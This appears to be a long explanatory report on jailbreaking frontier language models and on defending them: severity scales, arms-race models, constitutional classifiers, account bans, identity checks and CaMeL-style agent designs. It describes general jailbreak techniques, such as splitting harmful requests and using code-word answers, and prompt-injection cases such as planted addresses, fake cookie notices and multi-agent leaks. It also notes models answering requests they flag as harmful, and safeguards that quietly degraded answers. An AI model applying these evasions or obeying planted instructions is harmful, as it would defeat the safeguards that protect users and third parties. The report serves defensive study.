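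The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and tell the government about malicious activity.

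### Grading how bad a jailbreak is

The argument over Fable 5 would have been shorter if Anthropic and the government had agreed beforehand on what counts as a serious jailbreak. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

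Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

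The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. People can raise this level if the formula seems to understate the danger, for instance because the developer cannot quickly repair the weakness, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same output today would score zero for capability gain, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

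The Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0 under this rule, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did. The rule seems reasonable as a measure of immediate harm, but it doesn't account for a finding's value as an early warning. A tester who gets past the safeguards on a harmless task may be close to doing so on a harmful one, and a developer who ignores every CJS-0 report could miss the chance to fix the weakness while that is still easy.

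A jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps confidential can score zero on discoverability, but it gets the full score once somebody publishes it. Its severity can therefore rise overnight, which gives the developer a reason to finish the repair before the details leak.

### An old attack on a new model

The Fable 5 repair took less than three weeks. Some developers leave attacks working for much longer. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They report in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that the model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request, and using it took about 15 minutes.

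The researchers developed two attacks of their own, in about 45 and 150 minutes, which succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

This failure is not evidence that training on known attacks doesn't work. The old jailbreak was public before DeepSeek released the new model, so a regression test would have caught it, and the kind of repair Peng and colleagues describe would very likely have blocked it. DeepSeek either did not attempt a repair or made one that failed.

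A developer that releases a model's weights can still repair the version on its own service. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them, and Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can patch those copies. The developer therefore has to make any repairs to the downloadable version before releasing it.

### What the arms-race model says

The idea of an arms race between classifiers and their attackers long predates chatbots. Spam filters of the early 2000s learned which words appeared in junk mail, so spammers changed their words, and programmers had to keep rebuilding the filters by hand. *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, modelled this as a game. Each change to a message carries a penalty, and the spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that will get the message through. The filter takes this strategy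 into account and tries to detect messages that a spammer could have disguised at a low penalty.

Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores above 3, and a piece of spam scores 5. Each innocent word the spammer adds lowers the score by half a point and loses him one unit of value, perhaps because it makes the advertisement less persuasive. Four words are enough to get through. If the message is worth six units to him, he will add them. If a better filter requires eight words, he will give up, although he could still get through.

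In the experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, a filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes did much better than an ordinary one. But its design relied on knowing the spammer's costs and the changes he could make, and a developer of language models knows neither.

Later work often treats the defender as the player who has to move first. Let $d$ be the defence, $a$ the attack, and $L(d,a)$ the damage. For any such game,

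$$\min_d \max_a L(d,a) \;\geq\; \max_a \min_d L(d,a).$$

The left side is the damage when the developer commits to a defence first and the attacker responds, and the right side is the damage when the attacker has to commit first. For example, if a filter can watch for only one of two disguises, an attacker who chooses second uses the other disguise and always succeeds, while an attacker who chooses first always fails because the developer watches for the chosen disguise.

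A released model puts the developer in the weaker position, because attackers can study it for as long as they like. A repair reverses the order for one attack, since the developer can now respond to something the attacker has already done. How much this helps depends on speed. Suppose attackers need $F$ days on average to find a new attack after each repair, and the developer needs $R$ days to notice and repair it. The share of the time during which some attack works is

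$$\frac{R}{F+R}.$$

| Time to find a new attack | Time to repair it | Share of time with a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1 day | 80% |
| 60 days | 20 days | 25% |
| 60 days | 1 day | 1.6% |

This model is very simple, but it shows why an endless cycle need not be a stalemate. In the last row, both sides could continue forever, and attackers would usually have no working attack. For weights already downloaded, $R$ is infinite, so an attack that works once works permanently.

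The usual objection is that attackers need only one success, while the developer has to stop every attempt. Many people can search at once, so $F$ depends on the fastest of them, and whoever finds a universal jailbreak can share it with everyone else. This gives attackers an advantage, although the developer also needs only one example to start a repair.

The value of one success varies a great deal as well. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, is worth $V$ to the attacker and costs $c$ to try, the attacker profits on average only if

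$$pV > c.$$

A single spam message is worth almost nothing, so a filter that stops nearly all spam can ruin the spammer's business. Someone who wants a biological weapon may value a single success enormously and will tolerate a tiny chance of success $p$. An attack success rate that is acceptable for spam can therefore be far too high for weapons.

Some kinds of harm take many successes in a row. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needed a separate jailbreak for each of 100 exchanges, and each worked 90% of the time, the chance of completing the whole attack without a failure would be

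$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003,$$

or about one in 38,000. Real attackers can retry a failed step, but each retry costs time and gives the developer another chance to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle by working at every step, which is why OpenAI worries much more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones.

### Expert time per universal jailbreak

The cycle does not appear to be a stalemate, because finding a universal jailbreak can take much more work in a newer system than in an older one. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, a tester needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system. Finding one in another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

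The comparison involves only two systems. The tester spent the 10 minutes on the earlier system finding and exploiting a weakness that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the later one. Part of the 40-fold rise therefore reflects the repair of known weaknesses, which is what the cycle should achieve, but the rise doesn't show that inventing a new attack had become 40 times as hard.

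Progress was also uneven. Biological misuse was among the best-defended categories, and the institute often found jailbreaks for other requests much more easily. It had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and basic, widely available attacks still worked on some new systems. More capable models were not reliably more robust, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into its defences.

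Figures from 2026 show no further jump in the hours needed to develop a jailbreak. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. For GPT-5.6, in July, OpenAI says the institute often developed jailbreaks within hours, and that they seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact.

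These results concern cybersecurity, so they can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology. GPT-5.6's testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' outputs as they worked. A real attacker has none of this and would probably need much longer. Still, a criminal group or a government can easily spare a few hours of an expert's time.

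For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques and estimated what an attacker would spend using it to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every domain tested, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro the cost was less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

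GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's toolkit in the same month that OpenAI reported that experts had found universal jailbreaks within hours. The results are compatible because the toolkit recombines known techniques, while the institute's experts can invent new ones and had unusual access to the safeguards. Together, the results suggest that repairs have made known attacks on the best-defended models difficult, but that a skilled person can still find a new one fairly quickly. FAR.AI also found that every weakness in the other two models belonged to a known class with an existing defence, so those developers could close much of the gap by copying their competitors' defences.

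No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, despite 1,000 hours of testing in the bug bounty and thousands more by Anthropic and its outside testers, including the UK institute. This is the best evidence that universal jailbreaks can keep getting harder to find. But those hours combine the work of many people with different skills, so they are not comparable with one expert's six hours, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

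Even a temporary obstacle can be valuable. The UK AI Security Institute calls the time between when defenders anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious people can easily use it an "adaptation buffer". The buffer eventually runs out because building a model with a given ability keeps getting cheaper, and some developers will release theirs with weak safeguards. Until then, defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their software. In July 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but warned that this advantage may shrink as models improve.

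## Filters, account monitoring and identity checks

Someone seeking dangerous help from Claude Fable 5 faces defences beyond the model's own refusals. A separate filter scans the conversation as it happens, and Anthropic can review it afterwards and close the account. Defences like these can catch attacks that fool the model, and some use information from outside a single conversation.

### Filters built from written rules

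*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built its filters. The company started with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the filter should allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but block help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers of both kinds. Other programs then translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, and a model given descriptions of known jailbreaks wrote new attacks.

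The researchers trained two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If that estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it too impractical to use as a product.

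Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different combinations of defences. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input filter cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output filter as well cut it to 0.5%. The first two rates are low, probably because the testers had often reworded the questions so heavily that even the model with no safety training no longer gave the harmful answer.

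A later version was far more practical, raising the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test that included kinds of jailbreak the filters had not been trained on, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. The test used prepared attacks instead of people who could adapt to the filters, so it is weaker evidence about persistent attackers than the bug bounty is.

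### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could get past the input filter by scattering the pieces of a harmful request through innocent text. They could also have the model answer in code names or metaphors, which the output filter could not interpret without seeing the question. Attacks like these made the model less capable, though by very different amounts. On a set of hard science questions, one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another only to 49%.

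Anthropic responded with a filter that reads the question and the answer together. This worked better but took more compute, so the researchers added a first filter that uses less compute and selects which exchanges the second one checks. In the final version, the first filter is a linear probe, which multiplies numbers from inside the main model by learned weights and adds up the results. The main model has already computed those numbers, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter, and the system then combines the two filters' scores.

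The table compares these designs with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. An attack is high-risk if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
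| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is clearly large, but the security gain is harder to judge because testers found so few attacks on any design. They found one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts on the final design. At the third design's success rate they would have found only 1.7, so the result is no evidence that the final design is safer than the third. Testers also spent about 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third design, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

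### What a filter adds to training

These filters are trained models too, so they can fail on unfamiliar inputs just as the main model can. Nasr and colleagues broke all four of the separately trained detectors they attacked. According to SC Media, Fable 5's cybersecurity filters learned from harmful exchanges and attacks written by Anthropic's automated red-teamers. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters improved with more training data and more kinds of disguise, so people who argue that data can close the gap can fairly cite these filters as evidence.

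But a filter uses the data for one narrow job, and it can check the answer as well as the request. An attacker may disguise a question so well that it seems harmless, but a useful answer usually has to contain the harmful information in some form.

Developers can also change a filter without retraining the main model. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the filter over several weeks that summer. It rewrote the constitution to exempt harmless uses, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the filter. In its tests, the number of biology requests that triggered the filter fell by about 85%.

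### Fable 5's safety margin

For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
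| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests in the third category and some in the fourth, and calls this a safety margin. For example, suppose a filter gives harmful requests an average score of 4 and harmless ones an average of 0, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the filter blocks everything above 3, it misses 16% of harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 2 reduces the share of harmful requests missed to 2.3% but raises the share of harmless requests blocked to 2.3%.

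The margin also stops some jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker finds a wording that lowers the score of every harmful request by 1. Half of these requests get through with the threshold at 3, but only 16% do with it at 2. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the model's restrictions as broken soon after release. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had reached only the margin, or requests just beyond it, and none of the uses the company most wanted to prevent.

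When filters block a request to Fable 5, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Because honest users still get an answer, Anthropic can set the filters to block more borderline requests than it could if every block were a refusal. Attackers also get an answer, but it gives them little they couldn't already get. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the filters kept sending requests to that model.

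Anthropic says the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but they affect some users far more than others. A novelist may never notice them, while a penetration tester can hardly use the model for work. After the August update, Fable 5 still hands off questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it is not much use for professional drug research. The commentator thezvi called the launch safeguards "overeager" in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, has 60% fewer false positives. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

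### When layers multiply

If an attack has to get past several layers that fail independently, its chance of success is the product of its chances of getting past each one. Three such layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%.

For two layers $A$ and $B$, the general rule is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses}).$$

The last term equals $B$'s ordinary miss rate only if the layers fail independently. If $B$ misses every attack that $A$ misses, the last term is 1 and the second layer adds nothing. The table also gives an intermediate case, where each layer misses 10% of attacks and half of those get past every layer.

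| Layers | Independent failures | Half of the misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

In the middle column, the third layer adds almost no protection. An attacker who can adapt will also concentrate on the inputs that get past every layer, so the average over past attacks will overstate the protection.

Developers therefore want layers that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate filter agreed less closely than scores from two separate filters. Combining the probe with one filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters, probably because the probe uses the main model's internal state, while the filters only read text.

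Anthropic has also added a layer that seems much less independent of the model it monitors. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that prompts Claude after each reply to assess whether the conversation involved a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. With Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that has just fooled the model may also fool the model's review of it. A small separate filter is worse at interpreting conversations, but an attacker who has fooled the model still has to fool the filter.

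The objection is a good one, and the test can't settle it, because a conversation that fooled both Claude and the stronger classifier would not appear among the misses. But *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that leading models will often answer questions that they themselves flag as harmful, so asking the same model to judge the conversation can catch some harmful requests that it failed to refuse. Since June 2026, self-assessment has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

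Layers can also share faults in the surrounding software. During the bug bounty for the original prototype, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the system had a bug that released up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged an answer. Filters also give no protection when they are off, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

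### Making the search slower and riskier

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. Anthropic aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks so slow and expensive to find that it can notice the search before anyone uses one on a large scale. Filters slow attackers down, but noticing the search requires monitoring accounts over time.

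A limit on the number of requests per day is the simplest measure. It turns an overnight search into one that takes weeks, but the attacker still succeeds eventually. A ban can end the search. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $b$. The chance that an account succeeds before it is banned is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b}.$$

If each attempt has a $p = 0.1\%$ chance of success and accounts are never banned, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average, all from one account. If each attempt also carries a $b = 10\%$ chance of a ban, an account has only about a 1% chance of ever succeeding. The attacker still needs about 1,000 attempts but has to spread them over about 100 accounts. At $20 per account, the total is $2,000, which would not stop a criminal group. If each account needs a convincing false identity that costs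 $500, the total is $50,000.

The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failures. In practice, attackers who lose an account keep what they have learned, and they can rehearse on a model that nobody monitors before they risk an account.

Refusals that reveal less also slow an attacker's search, because an attacker who can't tell that a safeguard has triggered doesn't know to work around it. But they are unfair to honest users, since a legitimate researcher who can't tell either may trust a bad answer. At release, some of Fable 5's safeguards quietly made it less capable for people working on leading AI models, for instance on training systems or chip design. According to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), critics called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised two days after the release.

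Bug bounties put attackers' skill at finding flaws to defensive use, but they may be becoming less useful as a measure of security. Anthropic compared its automated red-teaming system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. Anthropic can use these attacks to improve its filters, but an attacker with a similar system might also find attacks in two days that bounty participants had missed. A long bounty that produces no universal jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of security than it seemed.

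### Watching accounts

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Reading a user's requests together may expose a project that was split into harmless pieces, and shared servers or odd phrases may link 20 accounts run by one group.

Anthropic has published some results of this work, including a study of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study covered only cases with enough detail to analyse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware sellers and others that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where it thought it appropriate. Another developer can then look for the same people before they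 try its model.

Only one of the cases in that document involved Fable 5 or a model of its class, and it concerned someone copying the model's abilities, not a cyberattack or a weapon. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was on general release for only the last few months of the period, and the document covers only misuse that Anthropic detected and considered notable.

Investigations still need a lot of human work. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate possible cyberattacks across many users with little or no human involvement.

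### Wrongful bans and privacy

Wrongly banning an account is worse than wrongly blocking one request, because it can stop someone from working. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and a customer sends 50 requests a day. That customer gets about nine false flags a year, so banning people at the first flag would eventually ban almost every regular user. If a ban instead requires three flags in one day, and false flags are independent, fewer than one such customer in 1,000 would wrongly lose an account each year.

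That is still nearly 1,000 people in every million, and the flags would not be fully independent. A virologist's questions resemble one another, so one false flag makes another much more likely. Sensible bans therefore depend on human review and a way to appeal.

Reviewing a case requires records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business traffic that reaches them through other companies' services. It says it will use this data only for safety and not for training, log every time a person looks at it, and delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. The records help Anthropic find attacks spread over many requests and identify false positives, so honest users get some benefit too.

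Even so, a hospital or law firm may be unable to let another company keep its conversations for a month. Anthropic has since developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for customers who want Anthropic to retain nothing. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that the system entered public testing in November. It looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's cloud storage. This should work well against an employee or intruder misusing the customer's account, but it may work less well if the customer is the attacker, since the customer controls the storage.

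### Verified access for professionals

An identity check provides information that the text of a dual-use request lacks. Anthropic says that whether penetration testing is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. It therefore offers Claude Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, only to selected security organisations.

Verification also lets a developer remove one safeguard and keep the others, so someone who steals a biologist's account can use the model's biology skills but not its hacking skills. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to give approved biologists a version without the biology filters but with the cybersecurity filters. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

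Identity checks are most likely to disadvantage people with a legitimate purpose but no institutional backing, such as an independent security researcher or a student. They are probably also weakest against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic warns that sophisticated groups can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and a government with a weapons programme could presumably set up a real laboratory with real employees. Developers therefore need to keep monitoring verified users, even if they block fewer of those users' requests.

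A provider may also know little about its ordinary customers. When Fable 5 came under export controls, Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals.

### Models that nobody can monitor

All these defences depend on the developer running the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any filter, and the developer has no account to ban and no log to read.

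An attacker whom one company bans can therefore move to an open-weight model, as one of the people in the Cisco Talos logs did after repeated refusals. The ban's effect depends on how much worse that model is. If it can do the same job, the ban only delays the attacker briefly. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find, so the filters protected very little for that task. For tasks that only the strongest closed models can do, the attacker has no open-weight model to switch to.

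Anthropic tries to preserve that difference. Fable 5's filters also screen for distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, and route suspected attempts to the weaker model. Anthropic is concerned that a copy could have most of Fable 5's abilities without its safeguards. But a developer that independently builds an equally capable model can still publish its weights at any time.

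## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Filters, bans and identity checks are meant to stop an attack or remove the attacker. A developer can also assume that some attacks will get through, and design the rest of the product so that a deceived model can do little harm. This approach suits agents, which are models that use tools to send email, move money or change files. If a planted instruction leads an agent to try to email a company's accounts to a stranger, ordinary software can still block the message.

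### Separating planning from reading

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees text from emails, files or web pages. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. When it summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a name. The privileged model can use that name to have the software display the summary without reading it, so instructions injected into the email do not reach the model that can use tools.

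*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a flaw in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address, so a line planted in them can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

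Their own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds labels and rules. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and labels every piece of data. The labels record where the data came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the rules and allows or denies the action.

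### One email request, with and without an attack

For Bob's document, the plan might look like this:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
title    = quarantined_model("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The privileged model writes all five lines before the system opens the notes. When the interpreter runs the code, it labels the notes as untrusted because other people can edit them. The address and the title inherit that label, since the quarantined model took them from the notes. The document's label lists who may read it, here the user and Bob. Suppose the last line may run only if the recipient is on that list. The table shows what happens with genuine notes and with three planted instructions.

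| Planted instruction in the notes | What the quarantined model returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bob's address and the right title | The interpreter sends the document |
| Forward all the user's emails to a stranger | Perhaps nonsense, which the plan treats as an address or a title | No emails go to the stranger, because the plan has no such step |
| Use a stranger's address for Bob | The stranger's address | The rule blocks the email |
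| Bob wants a different document | The wrong title | Bob gets the wrong document, if he is allowed to read it |

An ordinary assistant reads the request and the notes together, so any of the three planted instructions might work on it. Under CaMeL, only the last one works, and it does little damage.

A system could also ask the user to approve the email instead of blocking it. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a version that sends mail to trusted addresses automatically and asks the user before sending to any other address.

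### The exact guarantee

Let $u$ be the user's request, $\pi_u$ the plan that the privileged model writes for it, and $d$ all the data that the plan reads as it runs. The sequence of tools that the system uses is then $\pi_u(d)$. An attacker may control part of $d$ but has no influence on $\pi_u$, so the sequence must belong to the set

$$\{\pi_u(d) : d \in D\},$$

where $D$ contains everything the system might read. The plan fixes this set in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity, a term from software security. Untrusted text can determine which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a branch. CaMeL is also designed to make every action obey the rules. Both promises assume that the user's request is honest, and the second is only as good as the rules and the labels.

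The guarantee gives little protection if the plan has a branch for every possible action. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the rules turned off, the privileged model sometimes wrote a plan that could use any tool the file named. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded this way.

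Agents that operate a computer through its screen need plans with many branches, because the planner cannot know what will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for such agents. Their plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four in simulated office tasks. Most plans for web tasks need a step for dismissing cookie notices. In an attack they call branch steering, the researchers exploited this step by putting a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check, but some attacks got past each defence.

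Labels can also fail to follow the data. Garby and colleagues describe a program that first assumes a customer is rich and changes this to "not rich" only if the bank balance is low. CaMeL would attach a secrecy label when the program made that change. If the balance is high, the value stays unlabeled, and the program can send an email that reveals the customer is rich. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

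They found another leak in the ordinary software that restarts a plan after a failure. A secret can determine whether the rules block a plan, so each restart can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about that secret. Fourteen answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, since $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ and there are only 10,000 possible PINs. Garby and colleagues built their own agent language and used computer-checked proofs to show that programs cannot leak data in ways its labels forbid, except by whether they finish.

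CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to read a database and one to send messages. A user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user. Although each agent followed its own plan, an instruction planted in the database therefore made the messaging agent also email the applicants' details to an outside address.

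Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data to each other separately. They tested the fix with five models on simulated tasks divided among several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when CaMeL was applied to each agent separately, and never with the fix.

### Tasks completed on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, whose 97 ordinary tasks cover office work, Slack, banking and travel. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" this benchmark. Later reruns broadly support this for the attacks, but CaMeL failed many of the ordinary tasks. In a full rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, the rival system the paper presents, completed 59. The rerun used an adapter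 to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, which may have caused some of these failures, but *Kairos* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks.

Garby and colleagues measured how much of this loss comes from the rules. They ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its rules on and off, and compared it with Randori, an agent written in their own language.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
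|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, rules on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, rules off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so small differences mean little. But turning on the rules nearly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed, while stopping only a handful more attacks. The plan alone had already stopped most attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain.

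Randori does better because its plan can state in advance that it will trust a particular piece of data, which lets it pay a bill from a file, for example. In both of its failures, the user had asked it to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. Garby and colleagues could block this attack by no longer letting plans trust data in this way, but with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, that lowered the share of tasks completed from 75% to 62.5%.

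Planning in advance can lower task completion even without rules. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL on each agent, with no rules, lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner had not anticipated what the agent would find. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models get better at planning. Foerster and colleagues found a larger drop for agents that operate a screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, their system completed 31 of the 109 tasks that Claude could do without it, or 62 with five attempts.

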